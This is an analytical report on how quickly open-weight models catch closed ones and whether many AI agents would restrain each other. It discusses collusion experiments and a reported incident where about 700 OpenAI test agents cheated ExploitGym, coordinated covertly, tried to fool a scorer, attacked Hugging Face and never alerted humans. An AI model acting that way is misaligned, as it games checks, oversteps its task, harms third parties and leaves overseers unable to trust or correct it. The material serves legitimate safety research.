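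Rivals might also combine against the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the common argument that no project could gain such an advantage because innovations spread through trade and theft, other projects stay only slightly behind, and coalitions offset whatever lead remains. That argument depends on coalitions forming when they are needed. The second- to tenth-strongest countries could probably defeat the strongest if they united, but they seldom do, because they distrust one another and some prefer to side with the leader. AI developers might fail to unite for the same reasons, and they would have to reach an agreement before the leader turned its better model into chips, money and weapons.

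## How fast do the leader's capabilities reach everyone else?

Rivals may be able to copy capabilities that they couldn't invent themselves. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in the most capable models (the frontier) and its appearance in models that other people can obtain. Altman hoped that many AI systems would restrain a bad actor. Those systems could be nearly as strong as the best one if the lag is short, but may be too weak to restrain it if the lag is long.

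### What each channel transfers

A published paper can explain a training method well enough for another laboratory to repeat it, but readers still need data, computers and engineers who know the small adjustments that papers leave out. Less research is shared this way now. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and expected open models to fall further behind as a result. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* quotes the passage and replies that the gap seemed to be closing.

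Rivals can also rediscover a method independently, and knowing that it works helps them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier paper and a prominent hire had already hinted at its direction. Four months after the release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1. An updated R1 closed the initial gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. Open developers had taken longer to match GPT-4, more than a year according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

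In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers the abilities that the answers display and costs less than rediscovering them, but it doesn't transfer the stronger model's weights or training method. Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally, and they learn little about tasks that the developer's service refuses to perform.

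Theft can transfer a model that its developer never meant to release. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who takes only the weights can run the model immediately, but would need the training code and data to repeat its training. If the thief keeps the copy private, there is a second leader, and everyone else is as far behind as before. Successful thieves have little reason to announce themselves, so public evidence about such thefts is poor.

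When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the finished model, including people who could never train one. The other channels mainly help companies that can train large models.

Falling costs let others reach an old frontier without taking anything from the leader. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in January 2026, took a little over a quarter as many and scored 22 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. Catching up on a narrow skill can cost even less. A commenter on the post about AI 2027 cited a small model that became competitive with frontier models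 at school mathematics after $4,500 of further training. But the leader's costs fall too, and it can spend the savings on a stronger model.

### Running a model and improving it

People who download a model can run and fine-tune it. But to build a stronger successor, they need a large amount of computing power and the training recipe, meaning the data, the order of the training stages and the settings for each.

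Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A server with eight AI chips might sustain about 15 quadrillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, it would need about 20 years to repeat the training run, not counting the experiments used to develop the training method. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is nearly seven times larger.

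People who only download models therefore depend on the few companies that train and publish them. If those companies stopped publishing, the lag would grow by a month every month. Companies can quickly change their minds about publishing. The post about AI 2027 described Meta as extremely committed, for ideological reasons, to continuing its open releases, but Epoch's data list Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only through the company's service.

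Releasing a model's weights spreads some ability to improve AI, because anyone who downloads the model can use it to write code and suggest experiments for its successor. They still need chips to run those experiments, so a million downloads may not produce any new developers at the frontier. Whether one developer can get far ahead of the others therefore depends more on how many organisations can train a competitive model than on how many people download one.

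### How long the lag is

Epoch has published the most widely used estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the days between the two dates.

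Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted a closed model as "not significantly better" than an open one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. By this standard, open models lagged by an average of four months. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch had previously estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because it is smaller than the difference between the two standards.

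In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as one released five months before it. The second is a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. In a 32-step attack on one of these, a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier.

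AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests through most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also says they don't predict whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

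*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement. For each open model, it counts the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score and the open model's weights becoming public. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177.

| Measurement | What it tested | Lag |
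|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
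| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months for the best open model, 6 for the best American one |

Open models have stayed three to seven months behind on nearly all of these measures since the start of 2026. The post about AI 2027 cited a much longer lag of about a year.

Some analysts expect open models to catch up with the leading closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time halved from one era to the next. However, the trend has only three points, and the last depends on the choice of closed model, since open models took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 but six months to match GPT-5.2. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one popular index until the lag reached zero.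 Dborin doubted the forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the predicted day, which supports Dborin's doubts, although Raschka used a different index.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On Raschka's general index it was 95 days behind at release. Its hacking results were much further from the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation:

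| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on the engine that runs web code in Chrome | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 per cent figure comes from The Decoder's report on the tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The best American models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access, but they call the evaluation preliminary.

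The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did comparatively badly at hacking. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to write attacks, so their answers would contain few examples to learn from. But the test results don't establish how Moonshot trained the model, and a shortage of suitable training problems could also explain the result.

The gap between open and closed models varies a lot by ability. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models can therefore lag by four months on average but have hardly any lag in some dangerous abilities.

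The gap looks smaller to users than it does in the hacking tests. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, Kimi K3 ranked 16th overall and 10th for code in October 2026, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). It was 37 points below the leader overall, which under the standard rating formula means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 55 per cent of the time. These votes reflect preferences, and most people can't judge from a short answer which model would do better on a day-long task.

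Moonshot published the weights of the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Raschka found that the model was 64 days behind the first closed model with the same score. The lag had grown to 93 days by December only because time had passed. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest closed models, on a financial research test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

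### How benchmarks mislead

Developers can train a model on problems very similar to those in a public test, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, rebuilt its main index in October 2026 so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60 per cent of it. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12.

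Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole increase. 杨 (2026) points out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the new index also gives much more weight to long practical tasks. Open models may be worse at those. The 12-point figure also counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open before its weights were available. At that point, the best models people could download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader's 58. The gap fell to 12 a week later, when Moonshot published the weights.

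Public tests also miss models that a company has finished but not released. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI offered it only to approved security customers. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. If a 114-day delay were typical, an open model three months behind the public frontier would be nearly seven months behind what the leading company's own staff could use.

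Tuning and unreleased models make the gap look smaller than it is, but other features of the tests make it look larger. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the institutes tested the American models with their safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal who can't get past a closed model's safeguards might get more help from the weaker open model.

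### What a four-month lag means

The same lag can correspond to a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every *D* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead can complete tasks 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as long as its follower can.

| Time for task length to double | Factor for a 4-month lag | Factor for a 7-month lag |
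|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months and the leader's model can do eight-hour tasks, a follower four months behind can do four-hour tasks. If it doubles every month, the same follower can do only half-hour tasks. The Decoder reports that in a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks, the length that models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so the leader could handle tasks about twice as long.

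A stable lag therefore supports the case for many agents only while progress is moderate. In the previous section's example of self-accelerating research with *r* = 1.25, the first doubling takes four months and the tenth takes just over one. A follower that stayed four months behind the leader would be half as capable as the leader at the end of the first doubling, but about an eighth as capable at the end of the tenth.

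The lag might shrink as progress speeds up, because followers could use AI to work out the leader's methods sooner. But it would have to shrink as fast as the doubling time to keep followers from falling further behind. Cloutier and colleagues' figures offer a rough test. In the reasoning era, leading companies released a model every 120 days on average, so open models, which took eight and a half months to catch up, were about two releases behind. In the present era the interval is 51 days, and open models are three releases behind or slightly more. By this measure, open developers fell a little further behind even as their lag in months shortened. However, releases vary in size, and a company can release models more often by making each advance smaller.

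The ratio also doesn't measure power. A model that can do tasks twice as long might be far more useful, if the longer tasks include one that nobody could automate before, or it might add very little. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) compared models in June 2026 and found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model had reached 60. How much that nine-point gap matters depends on what people use the models for.

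### How many agents each owner can run

Even if everyone had the same weights, some owners could run far more agents than others. Anthropic ran roughly 30,000 agents at once on one internal platform in September 2026, far more than an individual with one server could run.

Amazon Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia lists 1.44 terabytes of chip memory for its eight-chip DGX B200 server. Loading the model leaves about 340 gigabytes for the agents' working memory, which holds the text each agent is processing. The memory each agent needs varies with the model and the length of the task, but at an assumed 5 gigabytes each, the server could hold 68 agents. Running 30,000 agents would take more than 400 such servers, or about 170 if the weights were stored at half a byte per parameter.

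Most people who want many agents would rent computing power instead. AISI estimated from advertised prices that a run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A total of 30,000 such runs would use 3 trillion tokens and cost about $1.4 million with GLM-5.2 or $36,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fireworks, which hosts models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

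A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could therefore afford to run many agents for a short time. Open weights would make them independent of the model's developer, but unless they owned enough hardware, they would still depend on a host, which could refuse service or cut it off.

More computing power can also make each agent more capable. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. That difference is larger than the study's difference between open and closed models. Two owners of the same model may therefore differ in how many agents they can run and in how much each agent can do.

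These figures weaken the idea that publishing weights makes people equals, but they don't show that the leader must outnumber everyone else combined. Cloutier and colleagues put Fireworks' volume at twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The comparison covers different months and leaves out ChatGPT, but it shows that people run open models on a large scale. For the founders' argument to hold, those users would have to act together against a dangerous system and have enough computing power available when they did.

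### The omission in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and build superintelligence within a few years. According to the post that criticises it, the scenario mentions "open source" only once, in a remark about activists, and its own events make this neglect hard to defend. In February 2028, a model can produce plans for an organism built from mirror-image molecules that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models lag the leader by one year, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029, yet the story continues to 2030 without mentioning the possibility.

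Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he did not expect open models to be good enough to make a devastating virus on their own before 2028, and that he thought few groups wanted one. He said he would be much more concerned if somebody showed him, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. For the later years, he thought a minor laboratory might release an equivalent of the best model from February 2027, but that by then the leader would have an "army of superintelligences". He thought these could use government surveillance to find terrorists, and would probably know how to stop a mirror-image organism or limit the damage. He said several times that he wasn't confident, and that the authors had very limited space.

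His answer is consistent with the calculation above. If capability doubles every month, a model one year behind is about 4,000 times less capable, and its owners could hardly compete with the leader. They could still do harm, because a model that can design a dangerous organism keeps that ability when somebody else builds a better one. His answer therefore depends on whether the leader's systems are under control, have access to enough surveillance, and protect everybody. The critic's case is also stronger now than when the post appeared, because the measured lags are mostly three to seven months rather than a year.

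The post adds that open models may be more dangerous if the leading companies slow down. Those companies would have more time to keep their own systems under control, but if open developers carry on, the public would get capable models before the powerful defensive systems described in Kokotajlo's reply exist.

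## Would many AI agents keep one another in check?

If open models stay only a few months behind the best closed ones, capable agents will have many owners. Altman expected the well-meaning majority of those owners to stop the occasional bad actor. That requires their agents to act against agents that do harm. Researchers now have some evidence about whether agents do this.

### Three arguments for balance

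Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 interview with TIME, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He wanted developers to make AI as open as possible, so that progress would be fast and malicious people would always be behind. If someone still produced dangerous systems, by bad design or on purpose, he expected "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police and armies do with dangerous people.

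The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were open-source. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere, yet the police keep their legal monopoly. He is right that police don't need everyone else to be unarmed, since they prevail mostly through numbers and organisation. But a state pays its police, trains them and authorises them to use force on other people's behalf. The owners of a million AI assistants would have no such arrangement, and most would be using their assistants for something else.

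LeCun wants the good agents to be smarter than the bad ones, whereas Brockman in 2016 wanted only that agents have about the same capabilities. If the best model has open weights, an attacker can download it too, so the defenders' advantage would have to come from greater numbers, more computing power or better organisation.

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky, argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people could live comfortably on what they own, whatever very capable robots want, if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people. Each robot would have a reason to uphold that law, because it would protect the robot's own property from the others. Hanson compared choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have little to sell, so it matters less to them whether the locals share their values than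 whether the locals respect their property.

Hanson's argument is weakest in assuming that one law would cover everybody. Colonial settlers enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. A commenter on Hanson's post added that fair markets have existed only where somebody stopped the most powerful from cheating, which might happen among plentiful, competing AIs but not under a singleton. The argument therefore works only if a balance of power already exists. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that people would in principle gain far more from an economy whose AIs wanted to please them than from one whose AIs merely traded with them.

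The most detailed proposal comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described very capable AI as a large collection of specialised services, each with a limited task, rather than the single mind with its own goals that people often picture. Some services could produce designs and others could look for faults in them. He also argued that people can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent systems that answer questions, and repeated the argument in a later AI Prospects essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

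On this view, collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous and more varied. Suppose an operator asks several systems with different training the same question. The systems can't communicate, have no memory of earlier questions, and are each rewarded for exposing errors in the others' answers. To deceive the operator, they would all have to choose the same lie without communicating, and any one of them could earn a reward by exposing it. Drexler concludes that people could use such systems even for work on AI safety.

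LeCun expects checks to arise on their own among agents that different people own, whereas Drexler's checks need an operator who selects the systems, limits their communication and decides what to reward. One company or government could do this with closed models, so Drexler's argument isn't a case for publishing weights, although open weights would give the operator more models to choose from.

### What balance requires

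Suppose one agent starts to do serious harm. The others will protect people only if five conditions hold:

1. **Comparable capability.** The other agents must be strong enough, together, to stop the harmful one before the damage is irreversible.
2. **Independent failures.** Whatever made that agent harmful must not affect most of the others at the same time.
3. **Conflicting interests.** The others must lose something if the harm goes ahead, or gain something by preventing it. Otherwise they may do better by ignoring it or joining in.
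4. **Detection.** The others must notice the harm in time and be able to distinguish it from ordinary activity, and somebody must be willing to pay for the watching.
5. **Loyalty to human owners.** Agents that restrain each other only for their own purposes may still leave people with nothing.

Agents could be comparably capable despite the lags of three to seven months that researchers measured in 2026, as long as progress is moderate and owners can pool enough computing power. The other four conditions concern how agents behave, and a short lag doesn't guarantee any of them.

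AI systems are less likely to all turn harmful if their risks are independent. Suppose there are five systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of turning harmful. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five turn harmful is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 0.001 per cent. If all five are copies of one model that may have a dangerous flaw, either all of them have it or none do, and the probability is 10 per cent. The table adds an intermediate case, in which there is a 2 per cent chance that a shared flaw turns all five harmful at once. The rest of each system's 10 per cent risk is independent.

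| Outcome | Five independent systems | Five systems with a 2% chance of a shared flaw | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one turns harmful | 41% | 36% | 10% |
| At least three turn harmful | 0.9% | 2.5% | 10% |
| All five turn harmful | 0.001% | 2% | 10% |

Even a small chance of a shared flaw makes it about 2,000 times as likely that all five systems fail together as it would be if they were fully independent. But independence also raises the chance that at least one system turns harmful, from 10 per cent with five copies to 41 per cent with five different designs. The different designs are much safer if four good systems can contain a bad one, but the copies are safer if a single bad system can do irreparable damage before the others react. Altman and Alexander disagreed in 2015 about which situation the world would face.

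### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Owners can modify their copies of a model, but unmodified copies do tend to be wrong together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that separate runs of the same language model, answering the same 50 questions, made errors with an average correlation of 0.68, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If *N* forecasters make errors with correlation *ρ*, together they are worth about this many independent ones:

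*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. A simulated market of ten honest agents running on one model was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so the researchers found no measurable benefit from the other nine agents.

The evidence on models from different companies is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been resolved, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. The paper suggests that the companies train their models on much of the same internet text, use similar methods to train them on human feedback, and build them on the same basic architecture.

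However, the study defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which makes even unrelated forecasters look alike. If two people who had never met both gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads, their errors would be perfectly correlated, because they would make the same error on each toss. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can call models too similar without first deciding how often independent models would agree, and on which questions.

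A better comparison of models' errors allows for chance agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different companies chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance for each pair. It concludes that counting companies may overstate how diverse a group of models is. An operator who wants independent checkers would have to test how the models fail.

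All of these studies measured wrong answers, not willingness to do harm. Two models could get the same forecasts wrong and still respond differently to a request for help with a crime. But models are likely to behave alike to some extent, because many owners start from the same few open-weight models, and distillation may pass on a leading model's flaws along with its abilities.

### Would agents cooperate against people?

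Some safety researchers think that conflicting interests among highly capable AI agents would not protect people from them. If twenty such agents could all do better by cooperating than by obeying their owners, they would have a strong reason to look for a way to cooperate. Human conspirators struggle because they cannot verify each other's intentions. AI agents might be able to verify them more easily, especially if they are copies that can predict each other's choices.

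The counterargument is that owners can also make offers, such as a reward for any agent that exposes a conspiracy. A large conspiracy fails if a single member accepts. This argument is more convincing for a large and varied group than for two equally capable systems that meet repeatedly, because each of the two has only the other to worry about. It also assumes that a conspiracy needs everyone to stay silent, but agents that could act quickly enough would not need to keep a secret for long.

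*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey led by Lewis Hammond, distinguishes three ways groups of agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals damage each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to. The argument that many agents would keep one another in check relies on some conflict between them, and it could fail through any of the three.

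The survey uses pricing software at German petrol stations as a case study of algorithmic collusion. Rival sellers compete for customers, but they all profit if prices stay high. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in simulated markets where language models set prices or quantities, and in one of these the models divided the market among themselves without being told to. Agents with rival owners will therefore check each other only if their interests conflict over the particular harm that people want to prevent.

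*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested collusion among agents that were supposed to cooperate. The agents divided up work such as software repairs or the transfer of hospital patients, and each combination of choices had a score for the whole group. The researchers gave some of the agents a private channel. They measured collusion by how much the private group's choices lowered the common score compared with normal operation, and also had a language model judge the conversations. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude when they had a private channel, even though nobody had told them to.

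The tendency to collude may be mild. Nakamura and colleagues illustrate unprompted collusion with a message in which one agent tells another which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which looks like ordinary coordination. They found many cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents planned to collude but chose actions that did no damage. A monitor that checks only messages would raise false alarms in such cases, while one that checks only results would miss failed attempts.

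### Does collusion survive when people intervene?

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) examined what happens after agents have started to collude. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen the other's complete log. The logs ran to at least 2,000 characters and the channel carried only 200 at a time, so the rules always required rejection. But the agents earned points for correctly judging the work, and accepting usually earned them more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted an episode as collusion if both agents accepted.

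He saved each pair's history after the second time both agents accepted, then restarted from that history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents still accepted.

| Condition after the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
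| The reward continues, but breaking the rule costs points and brings an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer. Without a reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, so the pair stopped colluding, although the remaining agent kept accepting most of the work it received. With a reward, the newcomer soon learned to accept the work too. When the newcomer was a different company's model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, but in only 13 of the 30 runs that paired GPT-6-Luna with Gemini.

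The agents had a rule they could not satisfy and a reward for ignoring it, so their collusion should not be read as a conspiracy against people. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages so that complete logs could get through, and then planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had waived a procedure, but they still usually rejected bad work when they could see it.

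The experiment supports Drexler's emphasis on design. The three models had independent makers but did not check one another independently, because the reward led them all to the same behaviour. An operator could end the collusion by erasing their memories or repairing the channel. Nobody could do that for agents that thousands of separate owners run on their own hardware. But those owners might give their agents different rewards, which Cahyono did not test.

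### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the agents' conduct from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of their messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

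OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they shared a store of software packages with other agents and turned it into a message board, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

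Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. They then spent most of their organised effort trying to fool this imagined check. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

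The agents organised themselves quickly. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others developed conventions for claiming a job, asking for a pause or vetoing a plan. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But coordination also often failed. In one case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead.

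Several agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents free-riding on the others' work. Sceptics of the balancing argument predict this kind of cooperation, although these agents were cooperating to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting power over people.

Few agents restrained the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed, but the veto stopped only that tactic.

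No agent alerted a human, and a search of the transcripts found only between three and six that had considered it. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the probability of none doing so would have been less than 0.1 per cent. The agents' chance of reporting must therefore have been much lower than 1 per cent, or their silence must have had a common cause. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone. An easy way to report, or a reward for reporting, might have changed the result.

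About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI. The attack is strong evidence that copies of one developer's models may fail to check each other when they share a goal, even when they run separately and some recognise that the group is doing wrong. It doesn't prove that the agents failed to do so because they were copies. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of their behaviour.

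The investigation itself had the problem of related checkers. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and in one case failed to mention that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught some of the errors but could not rule out that the reviewing agents had misled them.

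It is unclear whether agents with different makers and owners would have behaved better. All the agents in the attack worked for the same company on the same test, and none was assigned to protect Hugging Face. Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself by cutting off their access on 13 July. LeCun's argument is about a defender's agent with its own instructions and something to lose. Cahyono's mixed pairs are closer to this case, but they still had one operator and a reward that favoured going along.

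### Could competition push people out?

Agents could also fail to protect people without colluding. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies replace their managers with AI systems because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and their activity becomes too fast and complicated for regulators to follow. Eventually they use up resources that people, but not machines, need to survive. No system plots against humanity, and shutting down one company would not help, because a competitor would take its place.

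Critch's companies could meet four of the five conditions. They might be equally capable, have independent designs, compete fiercely and watch each other closely, but still do nothing for people because each pursues its own success. A singleton could stop the race, but it would carry the risks Bostrom described.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to the rest of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. The effects also reinforce each other, because companies can use the money they earn from AI to influence laws and public opinion, and new laws can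 then speed up the replacement of people.

Drexler's specialised services would not necessarily prevent this. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), which discusses his report, raises the concern that AI services will be better at goals people can measure, such as company profits or website clicks, than at vaguer ones such as giving users something of real value. A company could then have perfectly obedient AI and use it mostly to pursue the measurable goals, which are also the ones competition rewards.

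People could lose control through a race to automate even if their AI advisers were loyal. An optimist could reply that people with such advisers would foresee the danger, and that the advisers could warn shareholders and voters, draft regulations and help rivals negotiate limits. The optimist might conclude that if people still lost control, their AI must have been disloyal. But an adviser cannot end a race for one client, however well it understands the race. Each owner might see where automation is leading and still automate, because stopping alone would mean losing to those who continue.

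Carlsmith's example of the pharmaceutical industry gives the optimist better support. No economy has yet automated enough work to test the forecasts made by Critch and by Kulveit's group. Earlier waves of mechanisation also removed many jobs, but employers and governments still needed people for other work. Regulators could restrain automated companies as they restrain drug companies, provided governments still depend on their citizens when much of their revenue comes from machines.

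## Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

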